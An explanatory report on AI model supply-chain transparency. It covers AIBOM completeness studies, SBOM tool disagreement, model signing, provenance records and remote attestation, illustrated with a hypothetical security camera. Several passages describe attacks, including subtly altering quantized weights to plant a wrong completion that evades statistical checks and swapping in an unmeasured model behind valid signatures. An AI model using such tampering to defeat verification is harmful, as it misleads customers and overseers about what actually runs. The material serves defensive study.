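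The author enters the model's **hash** and the method used to calculate it. An author without access to the file should enter "unknown". This is reasonable, because a company that rents a model over the internet has no file to hash, but it lets an AIBOM follow the guidance while omitting the one entry that a customer with the file could check for itself. The guidance also accepts a hash of the weights, the model file or other related files, so two honest authors could hash different files and get different values for the same model.

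The guidance is voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a list that is "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a minimum. They also find some of its elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. The French agency ANSSI describes the list as likely to be adapted as AI develops in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Voluntary guidance can still become binding through contracts and purchasing rules, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

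### The camera's entries

Suppose the camera brand fills in these six fields honestly, using only what its staff already know. The app requests the language model by its alias, and the component maker delivered the person detector as a sealed library.

| Field | Person detector | Speech recogniser | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Person Detection 3", and the component maker's name for it | Unknown, varies by phone | "home-assistant-latest" |
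| Identifier | The component maker's part number | Unknown | The contractor's product code |
| Version | Library release 7.2 | Unknown, varies by phone | Unknown, because the name is an alias |
| Producer | The component maker | The maker of the phone's operating system | The contractor; original developer unknown |
| Lineage | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hash | Hash of the whole library; weights unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

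Nine of the 18 entries are unknown, and two more are partly unknown. The lineage row is empty for all three models. The brand has named the component maker as the detector's producer, but the component maker may have started from somebody else's model.

The brand could fill some of the gaps by asking its suppliers. The contractor knows which open-weight model it fine-tuned and can hash the files it produced. The host may have quantized those files before loading them, so the brand may also need a hash from the host. The component maker could supply a hash of the detector's weights without revealing them, because the file can't be recovered from its hash. It might still refuse if the weights were an unmodified copy of a public model, because anyone could discover this by comparing hashes.

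The brand neither supplies nor controls the speech recogniser, so it can only note, under the G7's element for data flow, that the app passes speech to the phone's own recogniser. An owner would have to ask the phone's maker for any other details about it.

An entry of "unknown" can also result from a refusal to disclose. CISA wants SBOM authors to state whether they don't know something or are withholding it, and says recipients may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential information. If the contractor has refused to name the base model, the brand can accurately enter "unknown", but the contractor should enter "withheld", which is more informative to a buyer.

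### What 97,940 generated AIBOMs contain

Public information about models is patchy too. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2,942,466 public model records on Hugging Face. They kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total, because these showed some sign of reuse and processing every model would have taken too long. They ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each one. The generator collects what it can find in a model's repository, including its metadata and model card, and writes a CycloneDX file.

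The generator also scores each file out of 100. For each of five categories, it divides the number of fields present by the number of possible fields and multiplies the result by the category's weight:

points = (fields present ÷ fields possible) × weight

It adds up the points and then applies penalties. Two or three missing "critical" fields reduce the total by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields reduce it by 5%, on top of any other penalty.

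The mean score was 54.31. The category averages show where the points came from:

| Category | Weight | Average share filled in | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 |

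The mean score is 4.7% below this total, which is roughly what would happen if nearly every AIBOM received the 5% penalty.

Any valid file gets the full 20 points for required fields, which are the format's name and version, a serial number and the version of the list. The generator can write all four without knowing anything about the model. The metadata scores are almost as uniform. Nearly every file had a purpose and a supplier, but almost none had the other three metadata fields, so most files scored 8 points for having two of the five.

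A filled field can also be useless. Erfan and colleagues found that 99.99% of the 97,940 files had a description, but only 211 had a meaningful one and the rest contained placeholder text. Licences appeared in 73% of the files, training datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 17% and intended use in none. At least some publishers had probably described what their models were for, so the generator may have failed to recognise the information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's methods could affect which fields appear.

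The score measures how complete a file is, not whether it is accurate, so a file with the wrong licence scores the same as one with the right licence. The researchers checked 100 files by hand, but only to confirm that they had copied the generator's scores correctly. The fields in their results also don't include a model's parent or the hash of its weights, which are the most useful facts for tracing a model into a product.

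The study also covers repositories rather than products, and no company supplied these AIBOMs to a customer. About 84% of the models generate text, and the breakdown by task includes only 1,082 image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about the small vision models in cameras. Many of the 269 models that shared the highest score, 68.7, were quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. A camera maker could download one of these copies and ship it without passing on any of its documentation.

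### When tools disagree about the same software

Companies rarely write SBOMs by hand. They use tools that scan a project and list its components, and these tools can give very different results. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three popular tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 projects in another programming language, Rust. They compared the results with each project's lockfiles, which record the exact version of every component that an installation fetches. On average, the tools found these shares of the components:

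| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

Most of the JavaScript gap comes from a disagreement about whether to list components that programmers use only to build and test software, which don't normally reach the customer. In the project js-framework-benchmark, Syft listed all 2,249 components needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 needed only for development. It therefore found 31% of everything in the lockfile, but a customer interested in the finished product might consider its list complete. Syft doesn't apply this rule consistently. In projects that used other package managers (the programs that install components), it listed both kinds.

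Other differences were plain errors. Trivy's filter for development components let through some of their dependencies. cdxgen, which had the best JavaScript results, skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples". The tools also sometimes gave the same component different names, so a customer searching for one name could miss the component in another tool's list.

When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. An empty SBOM is therefore dangerous, because a customer who trusted it would conclude that no flaw affects them.

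The same weakness matters for AI models, because a weights file that an engineer copied into the camera's firmware may not appear in any lockfile. One of cdxgen's methods looks for a component's name and version in file names, but cdxgen gives these matches its lowest confidence score, 0.25 out of 1. A file called "detector.tflite" wouldn't match, because its name contains no version number.

*Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools found between 17 and 332 vulnerable components in the same application. That range overstates how much the tools disagreed about the application's contents, because they also used different vulnerability data. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools on Python projects whose contents the researchers already knew. The tools were moderately good at finding packages but poor at identifying suppliers and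 licences. In the study by Prado and colleagues, none of the three tools ever filled in the supplier.

CISA is more optimistic, and says in its July 2026 document that better technology now lets recipients expect accurate SBOM data. The results for cdxgen partly support this, at least when a lockfile is available. But a customer who receives a list from an unknown tool with unknown settings has less reason for confidence. CISA's new fields for the tool's name and version would help, as would its field for the stage of development at which the author made the list.

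Tools that generate AIBOMs are newer. In preliminary tests on eight projects, *AIGen* (2026) was highly accurate on structured fields but did less well at writing descriptions in ordinary language. The G7's scheme puts lineage in a description, so the tool could handle this important information less well.

### Why companies don't supply AIBOMs, or ask for them

Friedman and Leiserson attribute the slow adoption of AIBOMs partly to a lack of agreement about what they should contain, which leaves customers unsure what to request and toolmakers unsure what to build. A supplier that makes an AIBOM for one customer may have to rearrange the same information for the next. They argue from experience, not from a survey of companies. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs and now advises industry on these practices, so he knows the field well but has a stake in the idea.

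Information is also missing because, according to the paper, many of the largest developers of commercial models treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. The gaps therefore affect some of the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson still want the form to include these fields, with the gaps marked, because a visible gap might pressure a supplier to fill it.

Carmakers and their suppliers have already resisted a similar request. The US Commerce Department proposed that companies submit an SBOM or a hardware list when declaring that connected vehicles complied with restrictions on Chinese and Russian technology. According to Morgan Lewis, the department dropped this requirement after comments about how sensitive the information was. Companies instead certify that they have investigated their supply chains and keep supporting documents in case the department asks for them.

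A detailed list can also create legal trouble for the supplier who writes it. Friedman and Leiserson note that a difference between the list and the product can be a breach of contract on its face. This gives customers a good reason to want an AIBOM, but it gives cautious suppliers a reason to offer a vague one or none. A supplier may also lose business by being candid. If the camera's contractor names a Chinese base model and its competitor names no model, a nervous buyer may choose the competitor even if both use the same one. That is less likely if every supplier has to answer the same question.

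Customers get little from an AIBOM they cannot use. The G7 agencies concede that an SBOM for AI does not improve security enough by itself, and that users need to connect it to tools that look for known flaws. A large bank may have the staff and software for this, but a small shop that buys two security cameras almost certainly doesn't, so it has little reason to ask for an AIBOM.

Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. They propose building on this practice by first requiring suppliers to know what is in their products and answer questions about it, while industry and government agree on a standard form. Full AIBOMs would become compulsory later. The first step is cheaper and keeps secrets inside the company, but customers have to trust that the internal records exist and are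 good enough.

### Does an inventory tell the customer what runs?

It is tempting to reason that if a supplier provides an inventory, the customer knows which models its product runs. This conclusion needs five premises:

1. The inventory lists every model in the product.
2. Its entries are true.
3. It is up to date.
4. The customer has received it.
5. The customer's own unit matches the release that it describes.

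A customer who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all five hold. Some premises fail more often than others, and some are easier to repair.

An inventory may be incomplete because scanning tools can miss components and an ordinary SBOM may leave out weights files. The product may also download a model after installation, or a sealed library may contain a second model that the brand doesn't know about. But a product usually has far fewer models than software packages. The camera uses three, which the brand's engineers could list by hand in an afternoon. For the sealed library, the brand would have to require the component maker to declare every model inside it.

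A bill of materials may be false because its author made a mistake, copied a false statement from a supplier or lied. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that an attacker can alter an unsigned list without detection. A signature prevents undetected changes, but CISA treats the accuracy of the contents as a separate matter. Some tools go further and sign the AIBOM during training, when they can observe the files and data directly.

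The best reason to believe an unsigned or unverified entry is that lying has consequences. Friedman and Leiserson point to contract law and laws against making false claims to the government. These laws work best when somebody can discover the lie. A customer with the weights file can check its hash, but lineage is much harder to check, and a customer of a remote model has no file. The first public clue to Composer 2's lineage came from outside the company.

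CISA expects a new SBOM for every new version of a product. This is manageable for a camera whose firmware changes four times a year, but a host can replace the language model on its server several times in a week. CISA acknowledges that such frequent changes could overwhelm both the producers and the recipients of SBOMs for online services. It suggests that customers could request the latest snapshot automatically through a programming interface. That would shorten the delay, but a customer investigating an answer from last Tuesday would need the snapshot from that time. The host would therefore have to keep old snapshots and record exactly when each model was in use.

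Some laws require manufacturers to hold an SBOM, but a manufacturer can hold one without giving it to customers. The contractor might give the camera brand an AIBOM under a confidentiality agreement, and the camera's owner would never see it. Friedman and Leiserson's first step partly solves this, because a customer who can ask "Does this camera use open-base-model?" and get a reliable reply doesn't need the whole list. This works when the customer knows which model to ask about, but it doesn't help an owner who wants to know what is in the camera. Friedman and Leiserson agree that the long-term goal is to give users the information directly.

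Even a perfect inventory for firmware 5.1 doesn't describe a camera that still runs 4.8. The brand can deal with this by keeping an inventory for every release, so that the owner can look up the one that matches the version number in the camera's settings. This is probably good enough for a camera that works properly and hasn't been tampered with. But if an attacker has replaced the person detector, or an update has failed halfway, the camera may still display "5.1". The inventory lists the hash that the detector file should have, but the owner can't tell from it which file the camera has actually loaded.

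## Signed statements about a model's origin

A supplier that wants customers to believe its inventory may offer an "attestation", but the word has three meanings, and a buyer who doesn't specify one may get the wrong kind. In government purchasing, it usually means a supplier's declaration, a form on which a company vouches for its own practices or products. Software engineers use it for a provenance statement, a digitally signed record of who made a file and how. In hardware security, it means remote attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software its machine has loaded.

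| | Supplier's declaration | Signed provenance statement | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A company's practices or product | A particular file | The software on a particular machine |
| Whom the customer trusts | The officer who signs, and the staff who briefed that officer | Whoever controls the signing key | The chip's maker, and whoever supplies the expected hashes |
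| What a lie costs | Possible prosecution, or a lost contract | The signer's reputation, and any penalty in a contract | The effort of breaking into the chip or stealing its key |

### The US government's form

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released the government's standard declaration, the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, in March 2024. Agencies generally needed it before they could use new commercial software. In the General Services Administration's version, *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), the chief executive or an authorised employee declares that "to the best of my knowledge" the company consistently follows a list of secure practices, including multi-factor authentication and regular checks for security flaws. Wilfully false statements may break a federal criminal law. Instead of signing, a company could submit a report from an approved outside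 assessor.

The form has no field for an AI model, and it covers only code that the company developed itself. The home camera brand bought its person detector and rents its language model, so it could sign truthfully without knowing the origin of either. It would have to declare that it keeps provenance records for components from other companies "to the greatest extent feasible", but it wouldn't have to hand over the records. The declaration also covers later versions of the product until the company reports that its practices have changed, so replacing the model would not require a new form.

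On 23 January 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) made the form optional. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) rescinded the two memoranda behind the requirement and called the process they had created "unproven and burdensome". Each agency now decides whether to ask for the form and whether its contracts should require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request. OMB says such a contract for a cloud platform should specify an SBOM of the live production environment. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware.

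The administration had already abandoned a plan to write the form into federal procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* reports that SAFECode, an industry software security group, did not share the administration's objection and did not find the form especially burdensome. Its main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices the government's standards body recommends.

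### Signing a model, step by step

A signed provenance statement is about a file, so a customer who has the file can check part of the statement. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation developed with industry partners. Suppose the camera's contractor uses this format to sign the language model.

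The contractor's software first lists every file the model needs. These include the weights, configuration files, and the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers the model can process. The software then hashes each file. It can hash pieces of a very large file in parallel.

The resulting list of file names and hashes is the manifest, and the contractor signs it once. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition, advises against signing each file separately, partly because the files could then come from different versions of the model. An attacker could, for example, combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would be valid. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

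The contractor can sign with a long-term private key or through a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, an employee or an automated program proves its identity through an existing account, for example at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links a signing key to that account. This leaves no long-term key to steal, but a thief who takes over the account can still sign.

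Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Such logs commonly hash their entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. Changing an old entry would change that final value. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries.

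The log lets customers check a signature long after the certificate has expired. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log also prevents a rogue insider from secretly releasing a model in the company's name, because the signature would appear there. The company has to watch the log to catch this, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor it for their own identity. A contractor that signs with an ordinary key doesn't need to use the log.

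At installation, the customer's software checks the signature and the log entry, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It must also check who signed. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to specify the address granite.preview@ibm.com as the expected signer. Without that step, an attacker could replace the model, sign the replacement with another account and pass every other check.

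NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators still have to enforce signatures manually when a server downloads a model. NVIDIA's signature doesn't protect operators who skip this step.

### Recording how a model was made

The contractor's signature so far supports what CoSAI calls an integrity claim, in which a named signer vouches for files with specific hashes. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the files, and a property claim might add a test score. The October 2025 version of the signing software records only file names and hashes, so its signature includes no information about the model's parent. Model cards are planned for later.

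The signing format borrows its layout from in-toto, a framework that can also record provenance. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), in-toto treats a supply chain as a series of signed records, which let a customer check that the expected steps produced a file. The contractor's record of fine-tuning might list the open-weight model (hash A) as its input and the fine-tuned model (hash B) as its output. The host's record of quantization would then list B as its input and C as its output. A customer with file C could trace the hashes back to A if both companies kept accurate records.

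*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to trust a contractor's account of how it trained a model. The prototype is a training service that monitors each job and generates the AIBOM itself. It records hashes of the datasets, the base model and the results, along with the training settings and software environment, then signs both the AIBOM and an in-toto record.

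If the contractor uploaded the unmodified open-weight model under a false name, the AIBOM would still contain its true hash, which anyone could match to the public file. But the contractor could prevent the match by changing a single weight before uploading, and the service would have no record of that change because it records only what happens inside it.

The customer has to trust whoever runs the service, because a single key signs every record. To keep users from tampering with the process, the service doesn't let them run their own code. They can train only classification and regression models on tables or images, and only in TensorFlow. The camera's person detector might one day fit such a service, but its language model would not.

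On one PC, producing an AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training ran. That was about 3% of the total time for the shortest jobs, which trained for 13 seconds, and under 0.2% for the longest, which trained for 231 seconds. The service has to hash every file, so producing an AIBOM for a model of several hundred gigabytes would take much longer, although training the model would too.

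Vandendriessche and colleagues also analysed possible attacks on their service. It would not detect a dataset that is valid in form but deliberately misleading, and an attacker who escaped the isolated training environment or stole the key could defeat it. They did not test for unknown flaws in the platform or its login system. The AIBOM covers only training, and they leave linking several AIBOMs into a full lineage to future work.

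The Trusted AI Bill of Materials, or TAIBOM, is a design for linking signed records from different organisations. Each organisation signs and versions its own part, such as a dataset, the training code, the weights or the software that runs the model. The record for a trained system points to the data and code used to train it, and the record for a deployed system points to its weights and settings. If somebody finds a flaw in a training library, a customer could follow these links to the affected models.

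A customer then has to trust every dataset provider and signer along the chain, as well as the systems that issue their keys. *TAIBOM* acknowledges that "trusted" does not mean secure, and it does not settle how to withdraw signatures if a component is found to be compromised. The paper compares TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four uses but does not measure speed or cost. It overstates TAIBOM's ability to detect poisoned training data, which is one of the four uses. A hash reveals only changes made after signing, so data that an attacker poisoned before signing would pass.

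For datasets too large to hash in full, *TAIBOM* suggests signing samples. Sampling is weak against small changes. If an attacker alters m blocks and a checker examines a random fraction f of all blocks, the chance of finding at least one altered block is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^m

With ten altered blocks and a 1% sample, the chance is under 10%.

### A valid signature and a false parent

Suppose the contractor fine-tuned a Chinese open-weight model but signs a statement naming an American one as the parent. The signature is valid, the files match their hashes and the log contains the entry, so the false statement passes. The procedure doesn't compare the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the named parent.

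Public records are unlikely to expose the lie. Hugging Face does not verify the parent that an uploader names, and uploaders list no parent for more than 60% of its models, according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*. Their tool compares samples of the weights instead. In a test on 15 models and eight possible parents, it identified all 13 true parents and reported no false ones. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and anyone using the tool needs the weights, which the camera brand doesn't have for a rented model.

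If somebody discovers the lie, the contractor still cannot easily deny having signed the claim. CoSAI expects customers to respond by trusting that signer less. Losing trust would harm IBM or NVIDIA, but it would do little harm to a contractor that can start again under a new name, so the camera brand would be wise to put the same claim in its contract. CoSAI also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which is hard to believe because a signed false statement is good evidence against the signer.

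### A signed model that someone then compresses

If a device maker quantizes a signed model to fit its chip, the developer's signature no longer matches the file. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wants whoever alters a model to sign the result. The device maker's signature would show who released the quantized file, but not that it was faithfully quantized from the original. To check that, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same bytes.

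Liu and Tsai (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026) examined whether outsiders could do this. They checked the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running compressed language models on personal computers. Two contained no usable weights file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, because none fully described how the publisher had built the compression software.

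The score of 0 out of 198 measures record-keeping, and the work may still be repeatable. Liu and Tsai tried to repeat it for eight files from four repositories, all by one unusually open publisher. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one file. They then added the number format of each block of weights, which they read from the published file, and changed one setting in the compression software. With these changes, they reproduced seven of the eight files on an ordinary PC processor.

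The setting controls how a processor rounds when it calculates a × b + c. It can round once at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The two results may differ in the last digit, which can lead the software to choose a different scale for a group of weights and therefore store different integers. Making every machine round the same way had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model tested, but it was not the default in September 2026.

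Compression software can use a calibration file, which records estimates of how much each weight matters, made by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated a published file from the same text, none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. Compressing the model with the new file changed 141 of its 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself and sign its hash.

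If legitimate copies of a model can differ slightly, an attacker can hide changes among the differences. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, about two million small, scattered changes could pass for ordinary rounding in the researchers' statistical test. Far fewer were enough to do harm. The researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly adjusting the stored numbers for a single word, and the test did not detect the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison of hashes would have detected it.

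Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of all the inputs and settings. Independent parties would repeat the compression and publish the results in a public log, so customers wouldn't have to repeat it themselves. This would not help if the original model was malicious, because a faithful copy would be malicious too. The attempts to repeat the compression covered only language models and one compression program. A camera's person detector may go through a chip maker's private compiler, and the detector's developer may refuse to give outsiders the original weights.

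### A signed model that never runs

A valid signature on a model file does not show that the product runs that model. For example, a camera might verify a correctly signed person detector while installing firmware 5.1, but still load the detector from version 4.8 because the update failed to replace a settings file that points to it. Or the camera might send its pictures to a larger model on a server and never open the new file. In both cases the signature is valid and the inventory correctly describes what the brand shipped.

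CoSAI recommends checking the signature again just before a program loads the model into memory. The old detector's signature is still valid, so the check would catch the outdated settings file only if it also required the current version. But an attacker who controls the camera can remove the check and leave the "verified" message in place.

The contractor can deceive customers even more easily, because they never receive the file that the server loads. It can sign its language model, publish the signature and then answer the owner's questions with a cheaper model. A signature ties a statement to a file and a signer, but it isn't evidence of what a machine is running. To provide that evidence, the machine has to report what it has loaded, using a key that its own software can't misuse.

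## How a machine proves remotely what it has loaded

With remote attestation, the machine sends a report with the hashes of what it has loaded to somebody who knows which hashes to expect. A company might use this to keep tampered laptops off its network. A customer of a remotely hosted model could use it to check a server they will never see.

### Five roles and two routes

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives names to the parties involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as a description of the architecture, not a formal standard.

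Suppose the home security camera's contractor moves its language model to a server with attestation hardware. The camera brand wants proof of what the server is running before the app sends an owner's question to that server.

| Role | Task | In the camera's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The server that runs the language model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The maker of the server's processor |
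| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that the right software should give | The contractor |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values and gives a verdict | The brand's own software, or an outside service |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The brand's app, which sends the question or refuses |

One company can fill several roles. If the contractor also ran the verifier, the brand would be back to taking the contractor's word.

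The evidence can take two routes. In the "passport" pattern, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed verdict, and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the "background check" pattern, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport pattern is convenient because the relying party needs to understand only the verdict and can accept it from many kinds of machine. However, the verdict describes the machine as it was when the verifier signed it.

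The AI company Cohere uses both patterns in Model Vault Encrypted, a hosting service in beta. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, servers with Intel processors get a passport, valid for only a few minutes, from an attestation service that Intel runs. For servers with AMD processors, a program on the customer's computer requests fresh evidence and checks it there, so the verifier and the relying party are in the same place. That program still depends on an online NVIDIA service to check the graphics processor.

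### Measured boot

In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it. The machine does this instead of running a program that hashes everything and reports the result, because an attacker could replace that program.

The machine first runs code in read-only memory. This code hashes the bootloader, the small program that finds and starts the operating system. The bootloader then hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts it. The kernel can then hash the files it loads. A tampered bootloader could report a false hash for the kernel, but the tampering would still be detectable because the read-only code has already recorded the bootloader's own hash. No earlier code hashes the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for it.

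The measurements go into a register in a security chip or in the processor. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it by this rule, where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

As the firmware company 3mdeb (2020) explains, the only other way to change the register is to reset it. After a restart the register contains zeros, so for a bootloader, a kernel and a weights file the values are:

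```
r1 = H(0  || H(bootloader))
r2 = H(r1 || H(kernel))
r3 = H(r2 || H(weights))
```

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a toy hash divides a four-digit number by 97 and keeps the remainder, and that the measurements of the three files are 42, 17 and 63.

| Step | Measurement | Register and measurement joined | New register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | | | 00 |
| Bootloader | 42 | 0042 | 42 |
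| Kernel | 17 | 4217 | 46 |
| Weights | 63 | 4663 | 07 |

If somebody swaps the weights file for one whose measurement is 20, the last step joins 46 and 20, and the register ends at 61 instead of 07. The order also matters, so measuring the kernel before the bootloader would give 51 even with the right three files.

The toy hash is not secure. After loading the wrong weights, an attacker could extend the register once more with a measurement of 18. This gives 6118, which leaves a remainder of 7, the expected value. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement for SHA-256.

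The final register value shows that something differs, but not what, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each measurement in order. The verifier recalculates the register value from the log and checks that it matches the signed one. The log needs no separate protection, because any edit to an entry would make the values differ. Linux's IMA component keeps adding measurements after the machine has started, so the log may include entries made after the value was signed. *IMA Event Log*, in the IMA documentation, tells verifiers to replay entries until the result matches the signed value and to discard the rest.

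The weights are in this example only because the kernel measured them. A register contains no trace of a file that nobody measured.

### Freshness, certificates and isolation

The chip signs the measurement together with a nonce, a random number that the verifier has just chosen. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report as

σ = Sign(H(code), nonce)

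where the signature uses a secret key that the hardware protects. Without the nonce, the contractor could save a good report on Monday, load a cheaper model on Tuesday and send Monday's report to everyone who asked. A report that contains Tuesday's nonce must come from after the verifier chose it.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the signed measurements may be older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have recorded its values at boot, long before signing them, and that its state can change immediately after signing. For example, a server that last restarted in March can freshly sign its March measurements in June.

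The verifier must also check that the key belongs to a real chip and not to software imitating one. The chip maker issues a certificate for the public key whose private half is inside the chip. A chain of certificates links this one to the maker's root certificate, which the verifier already has. Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in secure hardware, builds AMD's root certificate into the software that its customers run. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the company can therefore deliver reports and certificates through ordinary caching servers, which could withhold a document but not forge one.

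For a rented server, a signed record of startup isn't enough, because the server's operator could read or change its memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates a program, encrypts its memory and can attest to what it runs. Even the server's operating system can't read or alter the program's memory. Cloud companies often put a whole virtual machine inside a TEE.

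Language models do most of their arithmetic on a separate graphics processor, which needs its own protection and report. On Tinfoil's servers, the main processor checks the graphics processor's report at startup and stops if the check fails. A customer who verifies the main processor's report therefore also indirectly verifies the graphics processor's.

### Why a report can leave out the model

The processor measures a virtual machine at launch. The model's weights usually load from disk later, so a basic report covers the program that runs the model but not the weights.

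Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) shows why a designer might choose this arrangement. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and the paper is a reference design, not a description of how Anthropic serves its own model, Claude. It aims to hide customers' questions from the server's operator, to hide the weights from the operator, or both. The weights reach the server in these steps:

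1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores them outside the TEE.
2. The server starts a small loader program inside the TEE.
3. The loader sends a signed attestation report, containing a temporary public key, to the service that holds the decryption key.
4. That service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and runs the model.

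The design requires the loader to be generic. It can't contain the model owner's secrets, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract them, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect the same loader to work for many models. If the contractor used this loader, the loader's measurement would be the same whether it loaded the fine-tuned language model or a cheaper replacement. The brand could verify that its owners' questions went to a program that doesn't leak them, but it couldn't tell from the program's measurement which model answered.

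NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes a similar design. Its measurements include the boot chain, the drivers and the program that runs the model. The encrypted weights can be part of the machine's disk image, come from separate storage, or arrive over the network after startup.

These designs give the model's owner good evidence about the server, because the owner releases the key only to an approved program, but they give the customer much weaker evidence about the model. Birkholz and colleagues' machine learning example similarly favors the manufacturer over the buyer. A device has to attest before the manufacturer releases a model to it, partly to stop the device's buyer from seeing the model's details.

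### Measuring weights as the server reads them

A loader could hash the complete weights file at startup and add the result to a register. This works unless the program reads the file from disk a second time, because the operator could change it between the two readings. A hash tree lets the system detect such a change by checking each piece of the file whenever the program reads it.

Tinfoil (2026) describes its version in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Its software, Modelwrap, divides the model's files into 4 KB blocks and reduces them to a single 32-byte root hash. The method is similar to that of the signature logs, but it combines hashes in groups of 128 instead of pairs. A model with 140 GB of weights has about 34 million blocks, so four levels of grouping are enough to reach the root.

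When the program that runs the model reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and follows the hash tree up to the root. The program gets the block if the result matches the expected root hash, or a read error if even one bit is wrong.

The report still has to include the root hash, so Tinfoil puts the root hash in a configuration file and that file's hash in the kernel command line, a line of settings that the kernel receives at startup. The processor measures this line, and the signed report therefore commits the server to particular weights before it has loaded any of them.

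The tree stores a 32-byte hash for every 4,096 bytes of weights, which adds about 0.8% to the model's size. Tinfoil measured the same overhead. Preparing the 554 GB Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, but Tinfoil has to do this only once per version. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks. After that, the model answers at full speed because the weights are in the graphics processor's memory and the program no longer reads them from disk.

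### What customers of existing services can verify

If a model's weights are public, anyone can verify which weights a Tinfoil server has loaded by downloading the same version from Hugging Face, running Modelwrap and comparing the root hash with the one that the server attests. Outsiders can't download private weights, so a customer can verify that they are the same as last week's but has to trust the owner about what they are. In both cases the root hash identifies the files but doesn't show which model they were derived from.

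Customers usually reach Tinfoil's models through a router, which runs in its own TEE. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies the server for the requested model. The router's program contains a fixed table that links each model name to a public code repository, so Tinfoil can't quietly link a name to a different repository. But the router accepts the latest release from that repository, so if Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the router would start to use it. The release would appear in a public log, and the router publishes a list of the release and measurement it currently accepts for each model. A customer who needs one exact set of weights should therefore check the router's list rather than rely on the model name.

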